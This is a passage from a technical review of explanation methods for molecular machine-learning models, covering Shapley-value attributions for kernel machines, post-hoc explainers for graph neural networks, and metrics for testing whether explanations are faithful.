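These numbers are exact only for one definition of v, which includes a convention for the empty set. With no features available, two fingerprints do not differ, so the Gaussian formula would give a similarity of 1, but Mastropietro and colleagues set it to 0. The entire value of a shared feature comes from this choice, because adding one to a non-empty set never changes the Gaussian similarity. If the empty set had a value of 1 instead, the shared features would contribute nothing and each unshared feature would contribute −0.316.

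Mastropietro and colleagues then compared KernelSHAP with exact methods on models that identify molecules binding to an adenosine receptor. The table shows the median correlation between the KernelSHAP values and the exact values. The Tanimoto result comes from Feldmann and Bajorath's earlier study.

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 0.12 |
| Support vector machine, Tanimoto kernel | 0.68 |
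| Random forest | 0.99 |

Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that KernelSHAP approximates the Shapley values of support vector machines poorly, but this is probably only part of why it disagrees with SVERAD. KernelSHAP replaces missing features with values from the training data, whereas SVERAD leaves them out and gives the empty set a value of 0. The two methods therefore calculate Shapley values for different functions v and could disagree even if KernelSHAP tried every subset. The random forest results fit this account, because the two methods compared there both replaced missing features using training data and agreed almost perfectly.

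*Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) found the same contrast for ten protein targets. KernelSHAP agreed closely with a model-specific method only for random forests. For support vector machines, it assigned 90% of the total importance to fewer than 20% of the features, while SVETA and SVERAD spread that share over about 60% of them.

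Lamens and Bajorath also removed features, starting with the least important, and retrained the models. Performance was similar whichever method had ranked the features, and it stayed stable until they had removed about 2,000 of the 2,048. This suggests that all the methods identified useful features, but it does not show which ranking describes the original model, because redundant features can replace one another when a model is retrained. Lamens and Bajorath sensibly recommend comparing several methods, but disagreement may only mean that the methods define a missing feature differently.

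### Same predictions, different features

Two models can make the same predictions for nearly every molecule but base them on different evidence. In *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, Siemers and Bajorath (2023) trained 5,040 models to distinguish between compounds that act on different proteins, across 21 protein pairs. Half were random forests and half were support vector machines with the Tanimoto kernel. The two types of model made almost indistinguishable predictions.

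The Shapley values for the random forests and the support vector machines did not share the same overall pattern for any of the 21 pairs. Random forests often recognised a compound partly by the features it lacked. In the support vector machines, features present in a compound supported the correct class, while missing features mostly counted against that class or had little effect.

When Siemers and Bajorath coloured the atoms of individual molecules, however, both kinds of model highlighted largely the same substructures. The researchers regard this as an intuitive explanation for the accurate predictions. But a feature absent from a molecule has no atoms to colour, so the pictures leave out much of what distinguishes the models. A chemist who saw only the pictures would wrongly conclude that both models had learned the same rule.

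In the Gaussian model of Mastropietro and colleagues, the starting value was −4.61 on a scale where negative numbers mean inactive. For correctly classified inactive molecules, present features added 1.46 on average and absent features added almost nothing. The model classified these molecules as inactive because their features did not outweigh the starting value. Colouring their atoms would mostly show evidence against the prediction and would leave out the starting value that determined it.

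### Rewriting a Gaussian classifier

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, explain Gaussian support vector machines without deleting any features. Let P be the weighted sum of an example's similarities to the positive training examples, and N the corresponding sum for the negative ones. If the constant b is 0, the classifier's score is P − N. This score levels off near the training examples, so its slope there says little about which features matter. The new score is

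g = 2σ² log(P / N)

The function g has the same sign as P − N, so the predictions don't change, but it does not level off in this way. It also has the form of a small neural network. For each pair of one positive and one negative training example, the first layer compares the new example's distances to the two, and each comparison is a linear function of the features. Two further layers combine the comparisons. The explanation method works backwards, dividing g first among the pairs and then among the features, and takes about as long as two ordinary predictions.

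Bley and colleagues removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the predicted class changed. Their method came first or second on 8 of 11 datasets, and its advantage was greatest for strongly nonlinear models. None of these datasets consisted of graphs. The method should also work for a Gaussian kernel on explicit graphlet counts, but it would attribute the prediction to the counts, so someone would still have to find where those graphlets occur in the graph.

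Bley and colleagues applied a version of the method to molecules, in a model that predicts how unevenly electric charge is distributed. They described each molecule by quantities for pairs of atoms, which makes the explanation easy to draw on the structure. Oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule were important with either of two common descriptions. But the model relied on distant pairs of atoms with one description and close pairs with the other, so each explanation depends on the description as well as the molecule.

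### Learning which subtree patterns matter

All these methods explain a kernel that someone fixed before training. Nguyen, Nguyen and Mamitsuka (2021), in *Learning subtree pattern importance for Weisfeiler-Lehman based graph kernels*, make the importance of each pattern part of the kernel. They start from a kernel that compares graphs by the earth mover's distance between their nodes' colours. Unlike most such distances, this one gives a valid kernel, because it depends only on the overlap between the colours' proportions. With a weight for each colour, the distance becomes

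d(G, G′) = a − (1/H) Σ Σ w_c × min(p_c(G), p_c(G′))

Here a is a constant, H is the number of rounds, and p_c(G) is the share of G's nodes that have colour c. The sums run over the rounds and the colours in each round. Every weight starts at 1, and training adjusts them so that graphs of the same class move closer together and graphs of different classes move apart. The similarity exp(−γd), where γ is a positive constant, goes into an ordinary support vector machine.

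Nguyen and colleagues compared the original kernel with a weighted version on artificial graphs built around eight substructures, with random nodes and edges added. The four positive substructures all contained the same small pattern. Training used two positive and two negative substructures, and testing used the other four. Other similarities caused errors in the original kernel, which reached 82.4% accuracy. The weighted version reached 95% and gave the shared pattern a high weight. The gains were smaller on real data.

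| Dataset | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 86.95% | 88.37% |
| PTC-MR (cancer in rodents) | 64.86% | 65.44% |
| PROTEIN | 74.25% | 75.73% |
| NCI1 | 85.69% | 86.45% |

The learned weights are harder to interpret than those of a linear classifier. They cannot be negative, so a high weight on a nitro pattern means that sharing it makes two molecules more similar, not that the pattern raises the predicted risk of mutations. The weights also cannot move far from 1, because the squared changes in each round of colours may add up to at most 1. If 100 weights changed equally, each could change by at most 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues show some patterns from MUTAG and PTC-MR with different weights, but do not compare the weights with known toxic groups. The artificial test is good evidence that the method can find a planted pattern, but the results on real datasets mainly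 show a small improvement in accuracy.

### Shapley values for whole fragments

Overlap between subtree patterns causes many of the difficulties with weights and colours. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* (Roth, 2026) cuts each molecule into separate fragments with a standard set of chemical rules and treats the fragments as the players in the Shapley calculation. Most drug-like molecules have fewer than ten fragments, and even ten fragments have only 1,024 subsets, so a computer can try them all.

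To evaluate a subset, Roth computes the fingerprint of the whole molecule and keeps only the features centred on atoms in the chosen fragments. For a linear model, this corrects much of the distortion from weight-splitting. Redundant features centred in the same fragment count together, however training divided the weight among them. If a feature occurs in three fragments, each gets a third of its weight and the total still matches the prediction, whereas a heat map would give each fragment the full weight.

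The fragment boundaries also limit the method. A feature centred in one fragment may also describe atoms in a neighbouring fragment, but the method credits only the first. And if a nitro group and its ring belong to the same fragment, the method cannot show which of them mattered.

Roth tested the method on random forests and graph convolutional networks, a type of message-passing network. The method would also work for a support vector machine on the same fingerprints, since it uses only the model's output. On 6,492 compounds tested for mutagenicity, the fragments with the highest average values in both models included nitro groups on rings, epoxides and amines on rings, all known causes of mutations.

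The network gave one molecule a 94% probability of being mutagenic. One of its fragments had a Shapley value of 5.8, and a plain ring had 0.6. Roth replaced each with fragments that had negative average values. The network classified 92% of the new molecules as non-mutagenic when the first fragment was replaced, but still classified 81% as mutagenic when the ring was replaced. The Shapley values therefore ranked the two fragments correctly for this model. These tests are more convincing than deleting features because they used complete molecules.

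Calculating the Shapley values for the network requires removing atoms from the graph. The remaining atoms keep the properties they had in the whole molecule, such as their original number of neighbours, and the graph may split into disconnected pieces. The training data contained no such graphs, so part of a fragment's value may come from how the network processes unfamiliar inputs.

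## Explaining a trained graph neural network after the fact

A message-passing network does not assign a separate weight to each pattern, so reading its parameters rarely explains a prediction. Post-hoc explainers leave the trained network unchanged and examine how one prediction depends on the input graph. Most alter the graph and measure how the output changes, while a few trace the output back through the layers. Depending on the method, the explanation may be a set of edge scores, a connected subgraph, a set of walks or groups of nodes, so two explainers can give different answers for the same molecule without either being wrong.

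### Learning a mask over the edges

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph that is enough to produce the network's prediction. If Y is the predicted class and G_S a subgraph, they maximise the mutual information

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant because the network is already trained, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the network least uncertain when it receives nothing else. Trying every subgraph would take too long, so the method learns a soft mask:

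1. Give each edge a number m and the weight σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which lies between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each edge by its weight and run the network.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to raise the probability of the predicted class. One penalty keeps the total weight small, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.
4. Discard the edges with low weights and return the rest.

The mathematical step from subgraphs to masks assumes that the network is a convex function, but neural networks are not convex. Ying and colleagues justify the step with their experimental results.

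This objective favors subgraphs that make the network's prediction more certain. Suppose a network assigns a molecule a 70% probability of being mutagenic, with a nitro group raising that probability and a sulfonamide lowering it. Masking the sulfonamide raises the probability, so the explanation will tend to omit it. The selected edges may also form several disconnected pieces. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest piece when a chemist expects a single functional group, but in a molecule with two separate nitro groups this would discard one of them.

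PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keeps the objective but trains one mask predictor for many graphs. A small neural network takes the final vectors of an edge's two nodes and returns a number ω. During training, the edge's weight is

σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and a low value of τ pushes the weight towards 0 or 1. Once trained, the predictor explains a new graph in one pass, up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, which has to learn a new mask each time.

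Sharing the predictor also changes the explanations. In 1,3-dinitrobenzene, a benzene ring with two nitro groups, the molecule's symmetry gives matching atoms in the two groups the same vectors. PGExplainer must therefore score both groups equally, whereas GNNExplainer can keep one and drop the other. Consistent with this, in an example from the *Mutagenicity* collection, PGExplainer marked both nitro groups in a molecule, while GNNExplainer marked the carbon rings and part of one nitro group. Luo and colleagues count GNNExplainer's answer as a mistake, but part of one group may have been enough for the network's prediction.

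### Searching for a connected subgraph

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that nobody can convert edge scores directly into the importance of a subgraph. Their method, SubgraphX, scores connected subgraphs instead. It finds them with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and returns more often to the promising ones. Each sequence starts from the whole graph and removes nodes until the remaining subgraph is small enough. At each step, the search picks the removal with the highest value of

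Q + λR√(ΣC) / (1 + C)

Q is the average score of the final subgraphs that this removal has led to, R is the score of the subgraph right after the removal, and C is the number of times the search has chosen this removal. The sum ΣC covers all removals available at that step. The second term shrinks as C grows, so the search also tries removals it has chosen less often, and λ controls how strongly it favors them.

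The score is a Shapley value in which the whole subgraph is one player and every other node is a separate player. To save time, Yuan and colleagues sample the coalitions and include only nodes within L steps of the subgraph, where L is the number of layers. This cut-off makes sense for messages, which travel one step per layer. In graph classification, however, the readout combines the vectors of all nodes, so distant parts of a molecule can still affect each other's contribution.

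SubgraphX always returns a single connected subgraph. In 1,3-dinitrobenzene, a connected subgraph that contains both nitro groups must also contain at least three ring carbons to connect them, so it includes at least nine of the molecule's 12 non-hydrogen atoms. If the size limit is below nine atoms, the explanation can contain at most one complete nitro group.

### Tracing relevance along walks

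Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, start from the way a network uses its input graph. Every layer uses the same edges, so the output of a network with T layers contains products of up to T edge weights. Suppose the output is λ₁λ₂, the product of two edge weights that both equal 1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives each edge a score of 1, which adds up to 2 for an output of only 1. The second-order term

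∂²f/∂λ₁∂λ₂ × λ₁λ₂ = 1

assigns the output to the two edges together, and the total is correct. Schnake and colleagues prove that terms of order T add up to the whole output when the network is piecewise linear and has no constant terms.

Computing high-order derivatives is slow, so GNN-LRP scores walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the computation, in which each node is either the same as the previous one or its neighbour. GNN-LRP divides the output among the nodes of the last layer, then divides each node's share among the nodes that sent it messages, and continues back to the input. The share that reaches the input along a walk is that walk's relevance. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) gives the rule for dividing the shares in a simple graph convolutional network. One version replaces the weights W with W + γ max(0, W), which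 favours positive contributions.

If each of 30 atoms has two neighbours and a walk can also stay in place at each step, a three-layer network has 30 × 3³ = 810 walks, and a ten-layer network has almost 1.8 million. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the most relevant walks without listing them all. The relevance of a walk through individual neurons is a product of one factor per layer, so the best way to continue from a neuron does not depend on how the walk reached it. This reduces the search from exponential to polynomial time. The search is exact for walks through neurons and approximate for walks through nodes. A related procedure adds up the relevance of all the walks inside a subgraph, which gives a chemist one score for a nitro group, for example.

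GNN-LRP needs the network's parameters and a suitable rule for each type of network, but it doesn't delete anything from the graph. Unfolding trees do not show when a walk has returned to its start, so a picture of a highly relevant walk around a triangle can wrongly suggest that the network recognises triangles.

### Explaining a model in the user's own patterns

A neuroscientist may want to know whether a particular circuit influenced a diagnosis, but the classifier works with individual connections or learned vectors. *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs* (Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues, 2022) presents GRAPHSHAP, a method that explains predictions using patterns that need not be features of the model. The user supplies a list of patterns or extracts them from a dataset. GRAPHSHAP masks different combinations of them, records the classifier's output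 each time, and calculates a Shapley-based score for each pattern from these outputs alone.

Perotti and colleagues designed GraphSHAP for graphs such as brain networks, in which a pattern is a set of connections between named regions. Each pattern occurs at most once per graph, so masking it is simple. One kind of masking removes the pattern's edges, and another, called toggling, also adds any missing ones, so the score can reflect the absence of a connection.

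Twenty patterns have more than a million combinations, but an approximation that uses only the smallest and largest combinations needs about 40 comparisons. Perotti and colleagues tested the method on artificial graphs with 100 nodes and six planted patterns. The average scores ranked the patterns by how strongly each was tied to the class, from 0.0009 for a control pattern to 0.0263 for the strongest. These scores are small on a scale from −1 to 1, which is unsurprising because each pattern contained only ten of a graph's roughly 1,000 edges.

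The explanation does not have to use the model's own features, because one can change connections in the graph and measure the effect on any classifier's output. That effect does not show that the model represents the pattern internally, just as deleting an edge of a triangle does not show that a network detects triangles. If the list of patterns omits the real cause, the explanation may attribute the prediction to patterns that share edges with that cause.

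Abrate's counterfactual search tries to change a graph's predicted class by adding or removing as few edges as possible. In one example, removing one edge and adding another changed a patient's predicted class from autism to typical development.

| Method | What it uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Gradients for one graph | A weight for each edge |
| PGExplainer | Gradients and node vectors for many graphs | A weight for each edge |
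| SubgraphX | Outputs for altered graphs, number of layers | One connected subgraph |
| GNN-LRP | Parameters and node vectors of every layer | A relevance for each walk |
| GRAPHSHAP | Outputs for altered graphs | A score for each listed pattern |
| Counterfactual search | Outputs for altered graphs | Edges to add or remove |

### Two nitro groups, either of which is enough

Suppose an idealised network outputs 1 if a molecule has at least one complete nitro group and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 for 1,3-dinitrobenzene, and still does if one nitro group is deleted or if everything except one nitro group is deleted. The Shapley value gives each nitro group one half, as it did for the nitro and amino groups earlier. A user who saw only one of these results might conclude that a nitro group is irrelevant, decisive or half responsible.

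All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting one group tests whether the prediction needs it while the other is present. Keeping only one group tests whether it is enough by itself. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. A chemist who wants to change the prediction also needs to know that both groups must be removed.

The Shapley value also cannot distinguish this network from two others that behave quite differently. The table compares all three, assuming each outputs 1 for the whole molecule and 0 when both groups are missing.

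| Rule the network follows | Output with one group | Shapley value of each group | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either group is enough | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both groups are necessary | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each group adds one half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is the Shapley interaction. For players i and j, it is a weighted average, over all sets S of the other players, of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

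Here there are no other players, so the first row is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value means the two players can replace each other, and a positive one means they work together.

Interactions between single atoms can even recover the groups. If the players are the six atoms of the two nitro groups and the network follows the first rule, every atom has the same Shapley value, 1/6. But two atoms in the same group have an interaction of 0.3, and two atoms in different groups have an interaction of −0.2. A reader could use these values to sort the atoms into two groups and see that the groups are alternatives. This takes a lot of computation, since 30 atoms form 435 pairs and each pair requires an average over many altered graphs.

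The choice of players also affects SubgraphX's scores. When it scores one nitro group as a single player, the three atoms of the other group are separate players. The first group makes a difference unless all three atoms join before it, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, so it scores 3/4 instead of 1/2. The distance cut-off also changes the score. The nitrogens are four bonds apart, so in a network with three layers the second group is too far away to be a player. The published formula leaves that group out of every coalition, so the first group scores 1. A program that kept the distant atoms in place would give the first group 0.

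GNNExplainer would probably keep one of the two groups because of its size penalty, and its random starting values might determine which. PGExplainer would treat the two groups alike.

### Why edge scores do not add up to a pattern

Edges often affect a prediction jointly. Suppose a network outputs 1 if both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either bond lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but deleting both bonds also lowers it by only 1. If the network instead needs just one of the bonds, deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers the output by 1. Ying and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle. Their method evaluates all edges together, but its mask gives only one number per edge, so it does not show which edges depend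 on each other.

In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce SeeExplainer, which deletes groups of nodes as units. In a graph of n nodes, it chooses the roughly √n nodes with the most neighbours and assigns every other node to the nearest of them. It splits a group further if this raises the total ratio of edges to nodes. In nitrobenzene without hydrogens, this puts the nitrogen and its two oxygens in one group. SeeExplainer then deletes each group and each edge between groups, and keeps those whose deletion has a larger effect than deleting a single edge does on average.

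SeeExplainer achieved the best fidelity on all ten datasets, with both types of network that Chen, Xia and colleagues tested. Fidelity is higher when deleting the explanation changes the output and keeping only the explanation preserves it. For GIN, the average was 68.9, compared with 39.6 for the strongest older method. The size of this gain is hard to judge because the older methods had to use five fixed explanation sizes, while SeeExplainer chose its own, and a larger explanation can score well on both parts of the measure. SeeExplainer also deletes only one group at a time. It would return nothing for the network that needs either of two nitro groups, because no single deletion changes the output.

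Masks cause a second difficulty, because they produce graphs unlike the training data. If an explanation keeps three of 30 bonds and all messages have the same length, the average squared length of the messages falls to a tenth of its original value in the first layer. *NICE* shows that this shrinkage accumulates over the layers. A change in the output may therefore come from weak messages instead of missing information. Its remedy replaces a message m with

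√ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where ρ is the edge's weight and ε is a random vector as long as m. The average squared length then stays the same for every ρ.

The paper compared the two kinds of perturbation on detecting molecules with more than four rings. It measured how much support the original prediction lost, on a normalised scale.

| Edges kept intact | Masking the rest | Adding noise to the rest |
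|---|---|---|
| The expected explanation | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Random edges | 0.59 | 0.04 |

Masking hurt predictions almost as much when it kept the expected edges as when it kept random ones, which supports the paper's criticism. But the results with noise also barely differed between the two sets of edges. So, at least on this task, a prediction that survives noise is weak evidence that the intact edges caused it.

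Across eight datasets, the noise-based explanations from *NICE* matched the expected substructures better than those from older methods. The average AUC, for which random guessing gives about 50, was 84.0 for *NICE*, 76.4 for the best older method, 73.8 for PGExplainer and 63.7 for GNNExplainer. Recall, the share of expected edges found, was 8.7 percentage points higher for *NICE* than for the best older method. On the benzene task, however, another method had a recall of 97%, compared with 83% for *NICE*. These scores are meaningful only if the network uses the expected substructures, which is doubtful for ring counting, because the numbers of atoms and bonds are enough to count the rings.

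A third obstacle is that the number of possible explanations doubles with each additional edge. Counterfactual search can also add edges, so for a graph with 30 nodes it has 2⁴³⁵ graphs to choose from. Gradient descent, tree search and grouping make the problem manageable, but none is guaranteed to find the best subgraph. The exact search for relevant walks avoids this obstacle only because a walk's relevance splits into separate factors, which the effect of deleting a subgraph generally does not.

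Even the graph can depend on an arbitrary choice. Chemists may draw a nitro group with two double bonds, or with one double bond and opposite charges on the nitrogen and the other oxygen. *Aligning Molecular Graph Explanations with Chemical Identity via InChIfied Invariants* (Guidotti and Puglioli, 2026) found that attributions varied substantially between equivalent drawings of the same molecule. Guidotti and Puglioli converted the drawings to common features based on a standard chemical identifier. Equivalent drawings then had identical features in 99.62% of cases, up from 0.35% with a standard set of features, and predictions remained about as accurate. However, the new features omit whether a bond is single or double, so an explanation can no longer refer to this directly.

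### Generating a graph for the whole model

All of these methods begin with one graph and one prediction. GNNInterpreter, which Wang and Shen (2022) describe in *GNNInterpreter*, instead creates a graph that the network assigns strongly to a chosen class. It maximises

s_c(G) + μ cos(ψ(G), ψ̄_c)

where s_c(G) is the network's score for class c, ψ(G) is its vector for the whole graph, and ψ̄_c is the average vector of the training graphs in that class. The constant μ controls the second term, which discourages strange graphs that have a high score but little in common with the data. The method treats edges and node types as probabilities, so it can improve the graph by gradient ascent, usually in less than a minute per class. An earlier method, XGNN, trains a second network to build the graph and relies on hand-written rules about which graphs are valid.

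The generated graph can also serve as a test. If it lacks the pattern the network is supposed to detect but still gets a high score, the network can be fooled. Wang and Shen report that, on four datasets, the generated graphs contain the intended pattern when the model is ideal and can otherwise reveal its faults. They also argue that this approach can diagnose the kind of network described earlier, which answers "cycle" whenever it finds no house. A graph generated for that network's "cycle" class might contain no cycle.

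The similarity term cannot rule out every misleading graph, because it uses the network's own vectors. Each term of the objective has the same value for the unlabelled pair of triangles as for the ring of six, so the objective does not favour the triangles. If GNNInterpreter returned them, a user could wrongly conclude that the network had learned to detect triangles. Running the network on the ring as well would reveal the mistake.

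A single graph may also not be enough to describe a class, since molecules can be mutagenic for different reasons. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to XGNN. Its method, DISCERN, searches each layer for sets of coordinates that are active together unusually often in one class. It then looks for a realistic graph that activates each set, so several graphs can describe one class.

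Generating or finding typical patterns works best when the same small structures recur, as they do in molecules. In *GNNXEMPLAR*, Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) study the classification of single nodes in large networks, where structures rarely repeat exactly and a node can have thousands of others within two steps. They describe representative nodes with written rules, such as one about accounts that make many small payments, instead of drawing subgraphs.

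## How to test whether an explanation matches the model

Different explainers often mark different parts of the same molecule, and a chemist cannot tell by looking which explanation describes the network. Most tests alter the graph and measure how the output changes. Some compare the explanation with a pattern planted in the data, and a recent test trains a new network on the explanation.

### Sufficiency, necessity, faithfulness and plausibility

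Let f(G) be the probability that a network gives to its predicted class for graph G. The explanation R is a part of G, and C is the rest of G. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, call R strictly sufficient if no change to C alters the output, strictly necessary if every change to R alters it, and strictly faithful if both hold. Nobody can try every change, so in practice researchers measure averages:

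Suf(R) = average of |f(G) − f(G′)| over graphs G′ made by changing only C

Nec(R) = average of |f(G) − f(G′)| over graphs G′ made by changing only R

A good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec. Azzolin and colleagues convert both into scores for which higher is better and take their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

S = exp(−Suf), N = 1 − exp(−Nec), Faith = 2SN / (S + N)

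Plausibility compares R with the part T that a human expert expects. If both are sets of edges, it is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either:

Plaus(R) = |R ∩ T| / |R ∪ T|

The network's output does not appear in this formula, so an explanation can be perfectly plausible for a network that ignores it.

Nitroethane without hydrogens has four bonds: C–C, C–N and two N–O bonds. Suppose a network calculates the probability that the molecule is mutagenic by starting at 0.1 and adding 0.35 for each N–O bond and 0.1 for the C–N bond. The C–C bond adds nothing, so the whole molecule scores 0.9. The chemist expects the explanation to be the two N–O bonds. The table shows the results of deleting one random bond, either outside the explanation (for Suf) or inside it (for Nec).

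| Explanation | Suf | Nec | Faith | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One N–O bond | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Both N–O bonds | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Both N–O bonds and C–N | 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| All four bonds | 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The explanation containing both N–O bonds has an S of 0.95 and an N of 0.30, which gives a Faith score of 0.45. This is the highest score in the table, but the explanation is not strictly faithful, because deleting the C–N bond also changes the output. The three-bond explanation is the only strictly faithful one under deletions, but it scores lower because the C–N bond has a weak effect and pulls down the average. The scale is also misleading because a probability can change by at most 1, so N cannot exceed 0.63 and Faith cannot exceed 0.77.

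### The Fidelity scores

The most common scores delete a whole part of the graph at once:

Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without R)

Fid− = f(G) − f(R alone)

Fid+ estimates how necessary an explanation is for the prediction and should be high, while Fid− estimates how sufficient it is and should be low. Both are averaged over many graphs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also gives versions that count how often the predicted class changes, and notes that the versions based on predicted probabilities are more sensitive. Azzolin and colleagues show that the main scores differ in which changes to the graph they allow.

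| Score | Estimates | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Delete everything outside the explanation |
| Robust Fid− | Sufficiency | Delete random edges outside the explanation |
| Unfaithfulness | Sufficiency | Set features outside the explanation to zero |
| Probability of sufficiency | Sufficiency | Multiply what lies outside by its relevance scores |
| Fid+ | Necessity | Delete the whole explanation |
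| Robust Fid+ | Necessity | Delete random edges of the explanation |
| Probability of necessity | Necessity | Multiply the explanation by its relevance scores |

Papers name the fidelity metrics inconsistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* calls Fid+ "sufficiency", and *QGShap* (2025) uses Fid− for the effect of removing the important nodes, which is usually called Fid+. A reader has to check the formula before comparing numbers from two papers.

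In the nitroethane example, an explanation made up of both N–O bonds has a Fid+ of 0.7 and a Fid− of 0.1. Adding the C–N bond improves these to 0.8 and 0, and adding the irrelevant C–C bond changes neither, so the entire molecule gets the best possible scores. *BAGEL* (2022) also notes that the full input is a faithful explanation. For this reason, researchers usually report the explanation's size as well.

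Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fid+, its randomised version and the probability of necessity never penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. The randomised version deletes each edge with a fixed probability, so adding irrelevant edges doesn't change the chance of deleting an important one. They instead delete a fixed number of edges, based on the dataset's average graph size. Irrelevant edges then make each deletion less likely to hit an important edge, which lowers the necessity score, Nec.

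The test used GSAT, a network that selects its own explanations. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, randomised Fid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100. Nec with a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

The number of edges deleted from an explanation should be the same for every graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges and only one matters. Deleting 10% of a 10-edge graph removes one edge from the explanation, which is the important one half the time. In a 20-edge graph, the same rule removes both, so necessity appears to double although the explanation is the same.

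### Faithful by one score, unfaithful by another

A network may keep its prediction for a mutagenic molecule when a test deletes everything except the nitro group, but change it when the test attaches a sulfonamide, which is known to cancel the mutagenic effect. The nitro group therefore counts as sufficient for the prediction only if the test deletes atoms without adding any.

Azzolin and colleagues prove in general that an explanation can be perfectly sufficient under one set of changes and get the worst possible score under another. This can happen whenever some other graph contains the explanation but gets a very different prediction, because the second test can use only that graph. Such graphs are common in practice. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless its publisher also states which changes the test made. For example, a bank that certifies its own explanations of loan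 decisions could choose a test that gives them a high score.

They also ranked three networks by the sufficiency of their explanations on artificial graphs. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the test replaced the explanation's surroundings with those of another graph, but GSAT led 84 to 82 when the test deleted random edges instead. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself, though the proof does not depend on it.

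### Why a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that strict faithfulness is the wrong goal for many ordinary networks. Call a network injective if different graphs always get different outputs, and allow only changes that delete or alter existing parts of a graph. The argument for graph classification has four steps:

1. Suppose an explanation leaves out some node, edge or feature. The readout combines the vectors of all nodes, so the omitted item can affect the prediction.
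2. Because the network is injective, deleting that item changes the output probabilities.
3. The explanation is therefore not strictly sufficient, so a strictly faithful explanation cannot leave anything out.
4. The whole graph leaves nothing out, and every deletion from it changes the output, so it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary.

The only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph, whatever the network has learned. A network that relies on nitro groups and one that relies on chlorine therefore have the same strictly faithful explanation for a given molecule. When a network classifies a single node, that explanation consists of every node close enough to send that node a message.

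No message-passing network is injective on all graphs, because none can distinguish two triangles from a ring of six nodes. But the argument still holds for deletions, because they lower the number of nodes or edges. Colour refinement always detects this, so a network as powerful as colour refinement can detect it too.

A better objection is that strict faithfulness treats a tiny change like a large one. If the C–C bond in the nitroethane example changed the probability by 0.001, the explanation with three bonds would fail, even though a user who ignores changes below 0.01 could accept it. The theorem also requires a score based on probabilities. If the score depends only on the predicted class, most small changes don't affect it, and a small explanation can pass. Azzolin and colleagues note that explanations can be informative if they only have to be "faithful enough", and they mention doubts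 about whether training can produce truly injective networks.

Step 1 fails for a network that first selects a subgraph and then classifies only that subgraph. The classifier does not receive the omitted items, so deleting them need not affect the prediction. This holds only if the network still selects the same subgraph after the deletion and the selected nodes' features carry no information about the rest of the graph. If the classifier is also injective, every change to the subgraph changes the output, so a small explanation can be strictly faithful. Real networks of this kind often do not meet these conditions. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* warns that most faithfulness scores can overlook explanations unrelated to the prediction.

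### When deletion creates an unfamiliar graph

Suppose deleting a bond lowers a network's output from 0.9 to 0.4. We can't tell from the drop alone whether the bond was evidence for the prediction or the deletion produced a graph unlike any in the training data, for which the output is unreliable.

Fid− is especially vulnerable to this problem. In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a nitro group, which has only two bonds and is far smaller than the molecules used for training. A network that has learned the chemistry correctly may still misclassify an isolated nitro group, in which case Fid− gives a correct explanation a poor score. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* lists 16 earlier papers that measured sufficiency or necessity, 14 of which did not account for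 this problem.

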